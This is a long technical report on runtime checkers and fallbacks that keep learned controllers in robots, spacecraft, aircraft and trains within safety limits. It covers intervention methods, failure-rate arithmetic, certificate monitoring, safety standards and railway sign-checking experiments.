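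The simulation also has to cover the time between its sample points. If it checks the robot's position only every 0.1 seconds, a robot moving at 3 m/s travels 0.3 metres between checks, and the simulation could miss a narrow post. The designer can use smaller steps or add a margin to the limits. The backup set needs a margin too. If it is a single orbit, the slightest push takes the spacecraft out of it, so the fallback must be able to steer the spacecraft back.

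The software that plans the recovery doesn't have to be trustworthy, and can even be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a monitor can check each recovery path the planner proposes and store the last one that passed. If the planner later fails, the machine follows the stored path to the backup set. A plan certificate with an attached way out works this way. The check has to allow for anything that could move into the path before the machine gets there.

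### Switching, minimal alteration and blending

So far, the fallback has taken over completely whenever the checker refuses. Two gentler kinds of intervention change the controller's command instead of replacing it. Let u_c be the command the controller proposes, u_b the fallback's command and u the one that reaches the motors.

Switching sends u = u_c if the state after the next step is safe, and u = u_b otherwise. Minimal alteration sends the permitted command closest to the controller's. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) writes this as choosing u to minimise ‖u_c − u‖² while satisfying a set of barrier conditions. Blending mixes the two commands:

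u = (1 − λ)u_c + λu_b, with λ = e^(−β·max{0, h_I(x)}).

The controller has almost full control far inside the safe set, where λ is close to zero, and the fallback takes over completely at the boundary, where λ is 1. The constant β determines how close to the boundary the machine gets before the fallback has much influence.

The trolley used earlier to explain barrier functions shows the difference. Its motor sets its speed directly, and its fallback is to stop at once. Suppose the controller always commands a speed of 3 m/s, the checker runs every 0.1 seconds, the barrier condition limits the speed to 0.5 times the distance left, and β is 1 per metre.

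| Distance left | Switching | Minimal alteration | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 3 m/s | 1 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 3 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

Switching allows full speed for longest and then stops the trolley abruptly. Minimal alteration makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition, but it still slows the trolley well before the end because that condition is cautious. Under a condition that allowed a faster approach, it would slow the trolley later and more sharply.

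Dunlap and colleagues compared switching and minimal alteration in simulations of a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another from almost 10 kilometres away. The speed limit fell as the spacecraft got closer, and an aggressive controller ignored it. They tested two versions of each method, one with a safe set described in advance and one with a simulated fallback. All four versions kept the spacecraft within its limits.

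| Intervention | Safe set | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Described in advance | 1 |
| Minimal alteration | Described in advance | 3.25 |
| Switching | Found by simulating the fallback | 11.31 |
| Minimal alteration | Found by simulating the fallback | 13.33 |

The simulation accounted for most of the extra time. It covered only five seconds of the fallback, which is probably too short to reach a parking orbit from most states, so those two versions tested the mechanism but not the full guarantee. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switching where computing power is limited, and minimal alteration for real operations where the computer can handle it.

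Minimal alteration usually requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, which makes the solver part of the trusted base. It also needs a fallback in case the solver finds no permitted command. Blending needs no solver, which is why Singletary and colleagues chose it for an aircraft model with eight state variables. But blending can produce a poor compromise. If the controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture goes straight ahead. The fallback still gains full control before it is too late to turn, but the machine has wasted time and space.

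The choice between switching and minimal alteration also affects which certificates the checker can use. A certificate for a planned path does not cover an altered version of it, so the checker would have to test the new path too. A barrier condition covers a range of commands, so the checker can pick another command from that range. Switching therefore suits evidence and plan certificates, while minimal alteration suits standing certificates.

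When a person is the controller, the intervention has to make sense to them. A complete takeover is disruptive, but Hobbs and colleagues report that people trust a simple manoeuvre that matches their training. Minimal alteration and blending are smoother and leave the operator some control, though the operator may not notice a small correction unless a display shows it. With blending, the person and the fallback can work against each other. When an F-16 test pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the fallback more weight, but chose to leave the pilot more control.

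### How a fallback can fail

The fallback may depend on the same faulty perception as the controller, a problem that Simplex doesn't solve. If a robot refuses to drive on because its camera has failed, it can't use that camera to steer to a parking place. But it can brake in a straight line using only its wheel sensors, or follow a path that the checker accepted while the camera was working.

Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. The system is required not to act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a failed navigation unit must not cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. That requirement makes sense with a pilot on board, but if the controller is an unverified network, switching off the fallback leaves the network running with no backup. Such a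 machine needs a second, simpler fallback with separate sensors.

Repeated switching is less dangerous but still causes problems. After a refusal, the robot brakes. At the lower speed, the checker accepts the controller's next proposal, so the robot speeds up until the checker refuses again. Dunlap and colleagues saw this chattering when they combined switching with a simulated fallback. Each switch can be safe under the one-step rule, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that repeated switching can wear out actuators, interrupt equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

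One remedy is to latch the fallback, which keeps it in control until a release condition holds, such as a fixed time or an operator's decision. The checker then has to record that it has refused. Dunlap and colleagues propose a graded version. An ordinary filter first corrects the controller and hands back control at once. If that isn't enough, a latched fallback takes the spacecraft to a parking orbit. As a last resort, the spacecraft turns its solar panels to the Sun and its antenna to the Earth and waits for help.

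A fallback can protect its own machine but endanger others. A car that brakes hard may be hit from behind, and a robot arm that freezes may trap someone's hand. The RSS distance rule protects both cars by assuming that braking never exceeds the limit b_max, so a fallback that brakes harder breaks that assumption. The designer should test the fallback's movements against the same hazards as the controller's. The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and they forbid the system to act during aerial refuelling.

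Fallbacks for different hazards can also conflict, for example if the manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft leads into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions. A combined system chooses a manoeuvre that addresses both hazards, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate fallbacks are easier to verify, but the switch between them must address the most critical hazard first and may allow a lesser violation, such as leaving the permitted airspace.

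Finally, a fault in the controller can spoil the certificate for a safe action, as in the LiDAR design, so that the checker refuses it. If each use of the fallback carries a risk, frequent refusals can cause injuries across a fleet. Suppose a fallback causes an injury once in 100,000 uses, and a bug triggers it ten times a day on each machine. One machine would cause an injury about every 27 years, but a fleet of 1,000 would cause one every ten days. A controller could submit a new certificate while the machine continues on a path the checker has already approved, but where the evidence is noisy, each new attempt gives an unsafe action another chance to pass.

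### Why refusing a perception is different

The checker may also refuse a perception reported by the controller. Although the fallback replaces a refused action, refusing a perception only removes a piece of information. The effect then depends on what the rest of the software does without it.

The same checker with the same threshold can make a train safer or more dangerous, depending on which report it rejects. Suppose the train's camera software reports a stop signal, and the checker rejects the report because the evidence is too weak. Weak evidence of a stop signal does not mean there is no stop signal. If the software deletes the report and continues as if it had detected nothing, the train may pass a real stop signal because of the checker. If the software had instead reported a signal to proceed, rejecting the report would have made the train stop.

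The certificate should therefore support the claim that permits the more dangerous action, as the LiDAR certificate does for a clear road. A train should need evidence to proceed but should brake on even a doubtful report of a stop signal. This increases false refusals, but they lead to the safe state.

The rest of the system should also be able to see that a claim was rejected. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that does not test the idea, recommends that perception software report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. After such a report, the checker can keep the train able to stop before the signal until it has evidence for "proceed".

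This works only if the checker has some indication that a signal is present. If the camera misses the signal completely, the software makes no claim that the checker could reject. A trusted map of signal positions solves this problem, because the checker can then require evidence for "proceed" at every mapped signal and treat a missing detection as a reason to stop.

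## Measuring wrong acceptances and wrong refusals

A checker that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly refuses one safe action in 10,000, it stops the machine 3.6 times an hour, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift. To reduce this to one false refusal in 200 hours, the checker can wrongly refuse only one action in 7.2 million. The tolerable number of stops depends on the fallback. At 3.6 stops an hour, a warehouse robot that pauses for two seconds each time loses about seven seconds an hour, while a drone that lands each time may never finish a delivery.

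False acceptances add up in the same way. If the risk is at most one in a billion per decision, the risk over an hour of 36,000 decisions is at most 3.6 in 100,000. This is an upper bound because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The true figure may be much lower because errors cluster. For example, a stuck gauge can cause thousands of false acceptances in a row but only one accident.

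Official targets are mostly stricter than that. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and ISO 13849, a machinery standard, has five performance levels, a to e. Both limit dangerous failures per hour for safety functions that work continuously. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

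| Target | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Risk per decision, at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, level a (weakest) | 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| SIL 1 (weakest) | 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| SIL 3, or machinery level e | 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Aircraft, catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A checker with a risk of one in a billion per decision would meet only the first target. The comparison is rough because the figures in the two standards apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. The standards address design errors in software by prescribing development methods.

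Nobody can demonstrate a false-acceptance rate as low as one in a billion decisions by testing alone. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion decisions without a false acceptance, or 9.5 years at ten decisions a second. The designer has to estimate the rate from separate pieces of evidence, such as a proof of the checker's rule, measured sensor errors and known hardware failure rates, and use tests to check each one.

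### Why retrying defeats a per-action test

The hourly sum assumes one proposal per decision. Many learned controllers generate several candidate actions, or propose another when the checker refuses the first. Wan and colleagues show what this does to a checker that tests each candidate statistically. In their example, every candidate is unsafe, and the checker tests each one with a separate noisy measurement that wrongly passes it 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of k candidates passes is

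1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ,

which is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50. The controller needs no knowledge of the checker to benefit from this, because it only has to keep trying.

These figures assume independent errors. If the same error affects every test, retrying adds no risk. In the worst case, where no two candidates pass together, the risk for k candidates is k times 5%, so a false acceptance is certain with 20 candidates. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to assume the worst case.

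The problem affects checkers that score each action with a learned network or a few random simulations, but not those that evaluate a barrier condition at an exactly known state, where an unsafe action fails the test every time.

### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues address this by having the checker work out a set of acceptable actions before it considers any proposal. The designer then needs to control the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The controller can safely make any number of proposals if every action in the set is safe, but it might find an unsafe action if the set contains one, so the designer should assume that it will.

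They prove that the highest probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set contains one. This maximum is over all possible controllers, including one that knows the machine's true state and every sensor error. An action is "unsafe" here if there is no guarantee that the fallback will still work afterwards, so carrying it out does not necessarily cause an accident.

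The trolley from the section on certificates shows how to build such a set. Its speed must not exceed half the distance left to the end of the rail. Suppose the checker measures 4.0 metres, and the error exceeds 0.2 metres with probability one in a billion. Barring such an error, the distance is at least 3.8 metres, so the checker accepts any speed up to 1.9 m/s. Fifty proposals carry no more risk than one, because they all depend on the same measurement.

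With several state variables, the error limits all have to hold at the same time. Wan and colleagues give the example of 13 variables, each with a 95% confidence interval. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are right only 51% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires each interval to extend about 2.89 standard deviations on either side, instead of 1.96.

Over T decisions, the probability that the machine breaks its safety condition is at most

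ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η, or Σᾱ_t + η for short.

Here ᾱ_t is the highest probability, over all possible histories and controllers, that the set at decision t contains an unsafe action. The last term, η, is the probability that the design-time safety argument fails, for example because the fallback doesn't keep the machine safe as its proof assumed. If ᾱ_t is one in a billion, an hour of decisions contributes the 3.6 in 100,000 calculated above, and η is added to that.

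The bound still holds when the controller changes because none of its terms depend on the controller. A new controller may take the machine into different states, but each ᾱ_t already covers every history. So engineers can retrain or replace the controller, even while the machine is running, without repeating this part of the safety case, though they have to measure false refusals again.

If the checker derives the set by fixed calculation from a region meant to contain the true state, the sum reduces to Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside its region during the whole period. If measurement errors are normally distributed, a slightly wider region makes Γ much smaller. An interval that extends 6.1 standard deviations each way fails once in a billion measurements, and extending it to 7.6 reduces the risk for a whole hour of 36,000 measurements to one in a billion.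 But nobody has enough data to confirm that a real sensor's errors are still normally distributed that far from the average. Well before the interval is that wide, faults such as a loose mounting will usually account for most of the remaining risk.

The theorem also assumes a single checker between the controller and the motors. If separate checkers guard separate motors, the designer has to redo the risk calculation.

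### When the controller supplies the evidence

Wan and colleagues assume that the controller cannot change the accepted set by supplying information the checker lacks. An evidence certificate appears to violate this assumption, since the controller selects the readings. Their exception, described earlier, for content that cannot weaken the guarantee gives a way to extend the argument.

A larger set consists of all actions for which *some* selection of genuine readings would pass the checker's test. It includes every action the checker accepts, and the controller cannot influence it because it depends only on the readings and the test. If the designer can bound the probability that this set contains an unsafe action, the theorem's reasoning applies again. As before, the sensors must sign their readings and the checker must set its own thresholds.

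If LiDAR ranges are perfectly accurate, no selection of points can hide an obstacle larger than the mesh, so the probability is zero. If some ranges are occasionally false, the designer must allow for the most misleading selection. Suppose an obstacle blocks 20 pulses, the density check requires at least four points in that part of the view, and each blocked pulse has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of returning a false long range. Four points chosen in advance would all be false once in a trillion scans on average. But the controller can choose from 4,845 groups of four, so the risk may be as high as 4.8 in a billion.

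Plan certificates are easier to handle because the checker's test and its estimate of the state already determine which plans would pass, even if nobody lists them. If the test is sound, boxes or other proofs attached to a plan can only help the checker confirm that the plan belongs to that set.

### Watching a certificate in service

The design-time part of the risk, η, can grow after the machine enters service, because a worn brake or a heavier load may invalidate the model that a standing certificate depends on. A single step can show that the certificate's condition has failed if there are no random disturbances. When there are, the condition usually applies to an average, so one bad step is only weak evidence of failure.

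A typical certificate for a random system is a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Safe states have low values, the reverse of the barrier function h used earlier. If B is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) present monitors that test this condition while the machine runs. Each monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the certificate's value will rise by more than the condition allows. It raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. If the condition holds, no betting strategy can make money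 on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

In Giacobbe and colleagues' introductory example, a robot climbs towards a target, and its certificate assumes that it slips back on a quarter of its steps. Each slip scores +0.75 and each forward step −0.25. If the monitor stakes half its money on each step, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. At the assumed slip rate, the average factor is exactly 1. If the robot slips on half its steps, the money typically reaches the alarm level of 20 units in about 32 steps. If it slips on 30% of them, the alarm takes about 470 steps even with the best fixed stake.

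Small violations were hard to detect in the paper's experiments too. Giacobbe and colleagues changed simulated systems so that their certificates no longer held everywhere, and ran each setting 50 times. One monitor gave equal weight to all the observations it kept when placing its bets, while another gave more weight to those made near the current state.

| Change to the system | Alarms with equal weights | Alarms with nearby states favoured | Median delay of the latter, in observations |
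|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Feedback controller 5% weaker | 19 | 16 | – |
| Feedback controller 20% weaker | 50 | 50 | 2,264 |

At ten observations a second, 3,043 observations take about five minutes and 28,507 take about 48 minutes. The controller that was 5% weaker violated the condition throughout every run, but both monitors missed it more than half the time. Across 18 settings of this kind, favouring nearby states raised the average detection rate from 30% to 84%. This preference helps most when the certificate fails only in some places.

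Cao and colleagues tested their monitor on learned certificates. They also let the alarm threshold change during a run, so an engineer can choose between earlier alarms and fewer false ones. With valid certificates and a fixed threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, the highest alarm rate from any of 1,000 starting states was 0.9%.

Cao and colleagues then used the monitor to stop a robot arm controlled by a pre-trained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They injected faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. With an automatic stop at the alarm, it left in 40 runs using the fixed threshold and 19 using a threshold that favours early alarms. In some of those 19 runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. The guarantee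 for the early-alarm threshold allows false alarms in up to about 27% of runs, although none of the fault-free runs triggered one.

Both guarantees limit false alarms, but not how many failing certificates the monitor misses. Giacobbe and colleagues do bound the detection time for a violation that is large enough and lasts long enough. Halving the size of the violation roughly quadruples that bound. Engineers can use a monitor of this kind to decide when to withdraw a certificate or tighten its limits, but it's too slow to replace the check on each action.

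The false-alarm limit needs the same care as the checker's. Cao and colleagues restart their test for each run, so a machine that makes 100 runs a day at a 5% limit could have five false alarms a day. Dividing the 5% among the 100 runs gives a 5% limit for the whole day, but it raises the alarm threshold from 20 units to 2,000 and delays detection.

### Assuring the checker's own code

A proof about the checker's rule doesn't cover the machine code that runs on its processor. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this gap. Engineers at NASA write monitors in Copilot, a specialised language, and a compiler translates them into C. After each translation, the group's tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the C program raises the same alarms as the original when given the same inputs, without trying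 to prove the whole compiler correct. It shows that the two programs start in matching states and that each step keeps them matched.

The tool found several errors in the compiler, including unsafe use of memory. In one case, the C code treated the sign of zero as positive, whereas Copilot defines it as zero. A checker with that error might treat a stationary machine as moving forwards. The project took just under a year, and the verifier has 1,854 lines of code.

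Some parts remain in the trusted base. CopilotVerifier checks the output of the C compiler Clang with optimisation switched off, so an engineer who then compiles the code with optimisation has to trust Clang to preserve its behaviour. For decimal arithmetic, the tool proves that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, but not that rounding errors are harmless, so the designer has to allow a margin for them. The proof also assumes that the code responding to an alarm, which would start the fallback in a checker design, doesn't overwrite the monitor's memory.

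When the group used Copilot monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, the proof was one of three pieces of evidence. Randomised tests and memory measurements indicated that the monitors used limited time and memory, and further randomised tests indicated that they would not crash. This is reasonable for experimental flights, but tests can miss the slowest case, so a checker's designer should also calculate its worst-case running time. That requires a limit on certificate size, because a faulty controller could otherwise delay the checker by sending a huge certificate. If checking a point takes 2 microseconds and the checker has 10 milliseconds, it must refuse any certificate with more than 5,000 points. A late answer should also count as a refusal.

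The safest way to isolate the checker is to give it its own processor and make it the only device that can send commands to the motors. If the checker and controller share a processor, the operating system has to prevent the controller from changing the checker's memory or using up its time, so the operating system becomes part of the trusted base. Hardware faults need separate protection because one flipped bit can turn a refusal into an acceptance. Two processors can run the same check and allow the action only if both accept it, but this won't catch errors in the code they share.

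### How safety standards treat such a checker

The main cross-industry document is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024. It describes methods but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

The report sorts AI by its technology and its use. Class III technology is the hardest to assure because no known methods reduce its risk enough for use in a safety function. Many neural network controllers probably belong to this class. A checker-and-certificate design aims for usage level D, where the AI is outside the safety function and "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" prevent it from affecting that function. At this level, engineers can apply existing safety standards whatever the class of technology,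 and the AI may continue learning in service.

The controller might not qualify for level D. Level C covers AI with an indirect effect on safety, such as AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a bad controller makes the checker act more often. According to the report, no adequate methods are known for Class III technology at level C. The best argument for level D is a risk bound like Wan and colleagues', which holds for every controller and therefore doesn't depend on how often unsafe proposals arrive. If the designer's risk figure instead depends on the controller rarely proposing anything unsafe, level C seems more accurate.

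TR 5469 describes a non-AI supervisor that keeps an AI system within safe limits, and mentions barrier functions for machines that respond slowly to commands. It warns that overly simple limits can remove the benefit of the AI, and that supervision may be infeasible for very complex decisions. It assigns no numerical credit to such a supervisor, so the designer still has to justify the failure rate under IEC 61508 or the relevant industry standard.

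Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. The scope of Part 1 includes using non-AI safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, according to the German standards body's page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will give guidance, according to the proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will give worked examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*) closed on 11 April 2026, and the draft needs further approval before publication. A designer can use the drafts to prepare but should not base a claim of compliance on them.

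### A test plan

The team starts with fault injection because it can reveal that the checker is not actually in control. They write down the result they expect, then deliberately break each part the safety argument depends on.

| Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| Freeze a sensor at a plausible value | An agreement test detects it, or a second sensor triggers the refusal |
| Send an old, altered or oversized certificate | The checker refuses it within its time limit |
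| Stop the checker or cut its power | The fallback starts without a command from the checker |
| Have the controller write directly to the motors | The command has no effect |
| Flip bits in the checker's memory | The second processor disagrees and the fallback starts |
| Weaken the brakes to their assumed minimum | The machine still reaches its safe state |

The team should repeat each fault at the worst moments, such as at full speed or just after the checker has accepted an action, and measure the time until the machine is safe.

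The next step is to run the checker on recordings of normal operation. Each refusal may be wrong, and the team can examine its cause. Neighbouring decisions are too similar to count as separate tests, so hours are a better unit. If the checker refuses nothing in a thousand hours, the team can be 95% confident that its refusal rate is below about one every 330 hours, provided future operation resembles the recordings.

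Replay gives little evidence about wrong acceptances, because a normal recording contains few unsafe proposals. The team can add them by reconstructing the machine's true state at each moment, working out which actions would have been unsafe, and submitting those to the checker with the most favourable evidence available. Replay also can't show what would have happened after a refusal, so the team needs a simulator or a test site to find out.

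Finally, the team searches for inputs that the checker wrongly accepts. A program varies the machine's state, the sensor errors and the certificate in simulation, looking for cases where the checker accepts and the machine comes close to harm. It keeps the cases with the smallest safety margin and varies them further. The program should have the checker's source code and unlimited attempts, since the guarantee is meant to hold for any controller. For a mathematical certificate, a solver can sometimes do better than a search. Cao and colleagues used one to find definite counterexamples to two of their certificates. When the team finds a failure, it should work out whether the code, the evidence or the safety condition was at fault, and add the case to a permanent set of tests.

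A search that finds no false acceptances does not give a failure rate, because it does not sample cases as often as they really occur. To estimate a rate, the team can test the checker on rare hazards, then adjust for how often they occur. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 hours, and the checker handles 3,000 representative trials of it without a false acceptance. With 95% confidence, the checker fails in fewer than one in 1,000 such situations, so this hazard leads to a false acceptance less than once in 10 million hours. That would meet the SIL 3 figure for this one hazard, but only if the estimated frequency is right. If the situation really arises every 100 hours, the upper limit is 100 times higher, at one false acceptance in 100,000 hours.

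## Railways: checking signals read by a camera

KI-LOK, a German research project on certifying AI for trains, has made the most direct transfer of the car design so far. Its test case is a driverless locomotive in a shunting yard, where railways sort and park rolling stock. A neural network finds signs and obstacles in camera images, and a conventional program uses the network's reports to decide how far the locomotive may move. The project had already modelled that program mathematically and found it safe as long as the reports were correct. Roßbach and Leuschel therefore built a checker for some of those reports, described in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023).

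The three chosen signs are Sh0, which means stop, and Sh1 ("track free") and Wn7, which both permit movement. If the network classifies a stop sign as "track free", the locomotive may run into another train. Falsely detecting a stop sign only causes a delay.

### Two half-discs and an angle

The signs look alike. Each shows two half-discs, and only their orientation differs. The network's certificate contains the camera image, the name of the sign and a box around the place where the network found it. The checker cuts out the box, scales it to 206 by 206 pixels and turns it grey. It then uses OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, to trace the contours in it, and fits a line through each contour to measure its angle to the horizontal. It accepts the certificate if two contours of a suitable size meet four conditions:

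- their areas differ by at most 20%;
- their angles differ by at most 20%;
- they do not overlap;
- both angles are within 18 degrees of the expected value, which is 0 for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

The permitted ranges of angles do not overlap, so the same two contours cannot pass as two different signs. The second condition's tolerance is a percentage, so it allows less difference between small angles. Half-discs measured at 80 and 90 degrees pass, while those at 4 and 6 degrees fail, although they are closer to parallel. If the code follows the published formula, the check is strictest for the stop sign.

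The checker also doesn't test which track a sign applies to, so a genuine "track free" sign for the neighbouring track would pass. Roßbach and Leuschel left that question out, although a yard camera may see several signs at once.

### Almost no false detections, but many refusals

Few labelled images of these signs exist, so Roßbach and Leuschel generated their own. They took a few sign pictures, added blur and noise, changed the brightness, and pasted the results onto images filmed from trains. This gave 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. In *Certified control for train sign classification* (2025), they repeated the test on 45,472 new images with 74,935 signs, using video from the project's partners as the background. Both tests used three sizes of network.

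| Test and network | False detections, before and after checking | Correct detections, before and after checking | Correct detections refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, small | 4,597 → 2 | 25,514 → 21,714 | 15% |
| 2023, medium | 3,545 → 3 | 26,790 → 22,831 | 15% |
| 2023, large | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 10% |
| 2025, small | 17,440 → 1 | 40,563 → 32,902 | 19% |
| 2025, medium | 3,044 → 1 | 49,052 → 39,843 | 19% |
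| 2025, large | 10,135 → 0 | 41,598 → 37,793 | 9% |

For the smallest network in 2023, precision, the share of reported signs that are correct, rose from 0.85 to 1.00 (rounded). Recall, the share of real signs that the system reports correctly, fell from 0.58 to 0.50. The 2025 article gives a smaller drop for the same network, from 0.71 to 0.66, but it excludes the signs that the checker refused. Across all 74,935 signs, recall fell from 0.54 to 0.44. A check took about 0.7 milliseconds on a desktop processor, compared with 2 to 8 milliseconds for the network.

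The large fall in false detections doesn't give a failure rate for a real yard, because the images were synthetic and the published totals don't separate a false "track free" from a false "stop". The one remaining error that the papers illustrate was a false stop sign, which is the harmless kind. The checker was also an unverified Python prototype, and nobody has formally verified the OpenCV routines it relies on.

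Even a checker with verified code could accept false detections. The 2025 article claims that a correct checker would remove them all, but it also concedes that its rules accept some images that do not show the sign, so code that followed those rules perfectly would accept those images too.

### Why simulated trains overran signals

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues connected the real network and the real checker to their model of the yard. At each step, the simulation picked a video image that matched the train's position and the state of the signals. The network read the image, and then either the train moved or something in the yard changed, such as a signal.

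They also tested a shield that was given the signals' positions. It ignored detections anywhere else and stopped the train if the network found nothing at a known position. A third variant accepted all stop signals without checking them. They ran each setting 500 times. Distances are in arbitrary units.

| | Safe runs without the shield | Distance | Safe runs with the shield | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
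| No checker | 100% | 6.4 | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Checker for all signals except stop | 100% | 6.1 | 80.4% | 247.0 |
| Checker for all signals | 63.2% | 221.2 | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The runs with neither safeguard were all safe because the train hardly moved. In each one, the network soon detected a stop signal that wasn't there, so the train stopped.

The full checker removed every false detection, so the train could travel, but more than a third of the runs became unsafe. Gruteser and colleagues traced the cause by replaying individual runs. A signal first showed permission to proceed, then changed back to stop. The network read both correctly, but the checker rejected the stop detection, so the train continued under the old permission and passed the signal. The shield did not prevent this because it had already registered a detection at that position. The checker had particular trouble confirming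 stop signals. The percentage tolerance on angles may be one reason, though Gruteser and colleagues do not mention it.

The software had treated a refused perception as if there were nothing to see. Letting stop signals through unchecked removed most of the damage, and the remaining difference between 80.4% and 82.8% could be chance with 500 runs each. But the checker then made the train no safer than the shield alone, probably because most of the network's false detections were stop signals, so the simulation rarely produced the false "track free" that the checker was built to catch.

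About one run in six was still unsafe in the best setting that allowed the train to travel, because the network sometimes missed a signal that had gone back to stop. One remedy, which Gruteser and colleagues did not test, would be for a permission to lapse unless new certificates keep renewing it until the locomotive reaches the signal. At 20 km/h and ten images a second, a permission that lasts for ten images covers 5.6 metres. If the system confirms a sign in half of all images and its errors are independent, it would miss ten in a row about once in 1,000 times. However, a dirty sign would be hard to read in every image, so those errors would not be independent.

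### The checkers that railways already have

Railways have supervised human drivers with simple, trusted machines for decades. An interlocking is a trackside system that clears a signal only when the points are locked in the right position and no conflicting route is set. A train protection system then enforces the signal. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), trackside equipment sends the train a movement authority, which sets how far and how fast it may go. An onboard computer compares the train's speed with the distance left and applies the brakes if the driver has not braked in time. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska put both kinds of system at SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*.

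In a checker-and-certificate design, the driver would be the controller, but the driver does not have to submit any evidence because the checker gets its limits from the track. The checker tests an inequality between speed and distance, much like the barrier condition for the heavy trolley. Software can replace the driver without any change to this protection. *Siemens delivers first Nordic ATO over ETCS mainline trial in Finland* (Higgins, 2026) describes a trial in which an automatic system drove a train at up to 100 km/h under continuous ETCS supervision. That system was semi-automated, but a learned one would face the same limits.

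A movement authority also reduces the remaining perception task. AutomatedTrain, a German project on driverless depot movements, assumes full ETCS supervision. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), the project's obstacle detection therefore does not need to cover collisions between trains.

A train needs a camera to read signals only where it does not receive their state electronically. Bocault (2024) explains that automatic metros, which date from the 1980s, need special equipment on both the track and the train, whereas developers want autonomous trains to run on existing tracks. *Alstom automated train*, in Rail Technology Magazine, reports that Alstom's ARTE project takes this approach, using image recognition in place of trackside ETCS equipment. Other railways are replacing the signals, and those that can afford to do so no longer need a certificate for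 signs. The Waldenburg Railway in Switzerland, for example, has a new radio-based system on its 13-kilometre line and plans driverless movements in its depot by the end of 2026 (Higgins, 2026, *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains*).

### Obstacles on open lines

A movement authority does not show whether a tree or a person is on the track. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) points out that closed metro systems largely avoid this problem because no forests or roads adjoin their tracks. On open lines, a driver or a sensor has to watch the track, and has to see much further ahead than in a car because trains take so long to stop.

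The most detailed recent figures come from a Dutch trial between June and September 2025. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes 49 runs in driverless mode between Hengelo and Enschede, covering about 392 km with a safety driver aboard. A neural network searched images from a stereo camera for people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. The system treated the nearest object on the track, or within half a metre of it, as the end of the movement authority, like a red signal. For an object slightly further out, it lowered the speed limit. The driving software needed no changes because it only had to apply another limit.

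The camera detected people reliably up to 50 metres away. The trial's estimates allow one second to react and assume braking at 1.1 m/s².

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m |
| 34 km/h | 50 m |
| 40 km/h | 68 m |
| 80 km/h | 247 m |

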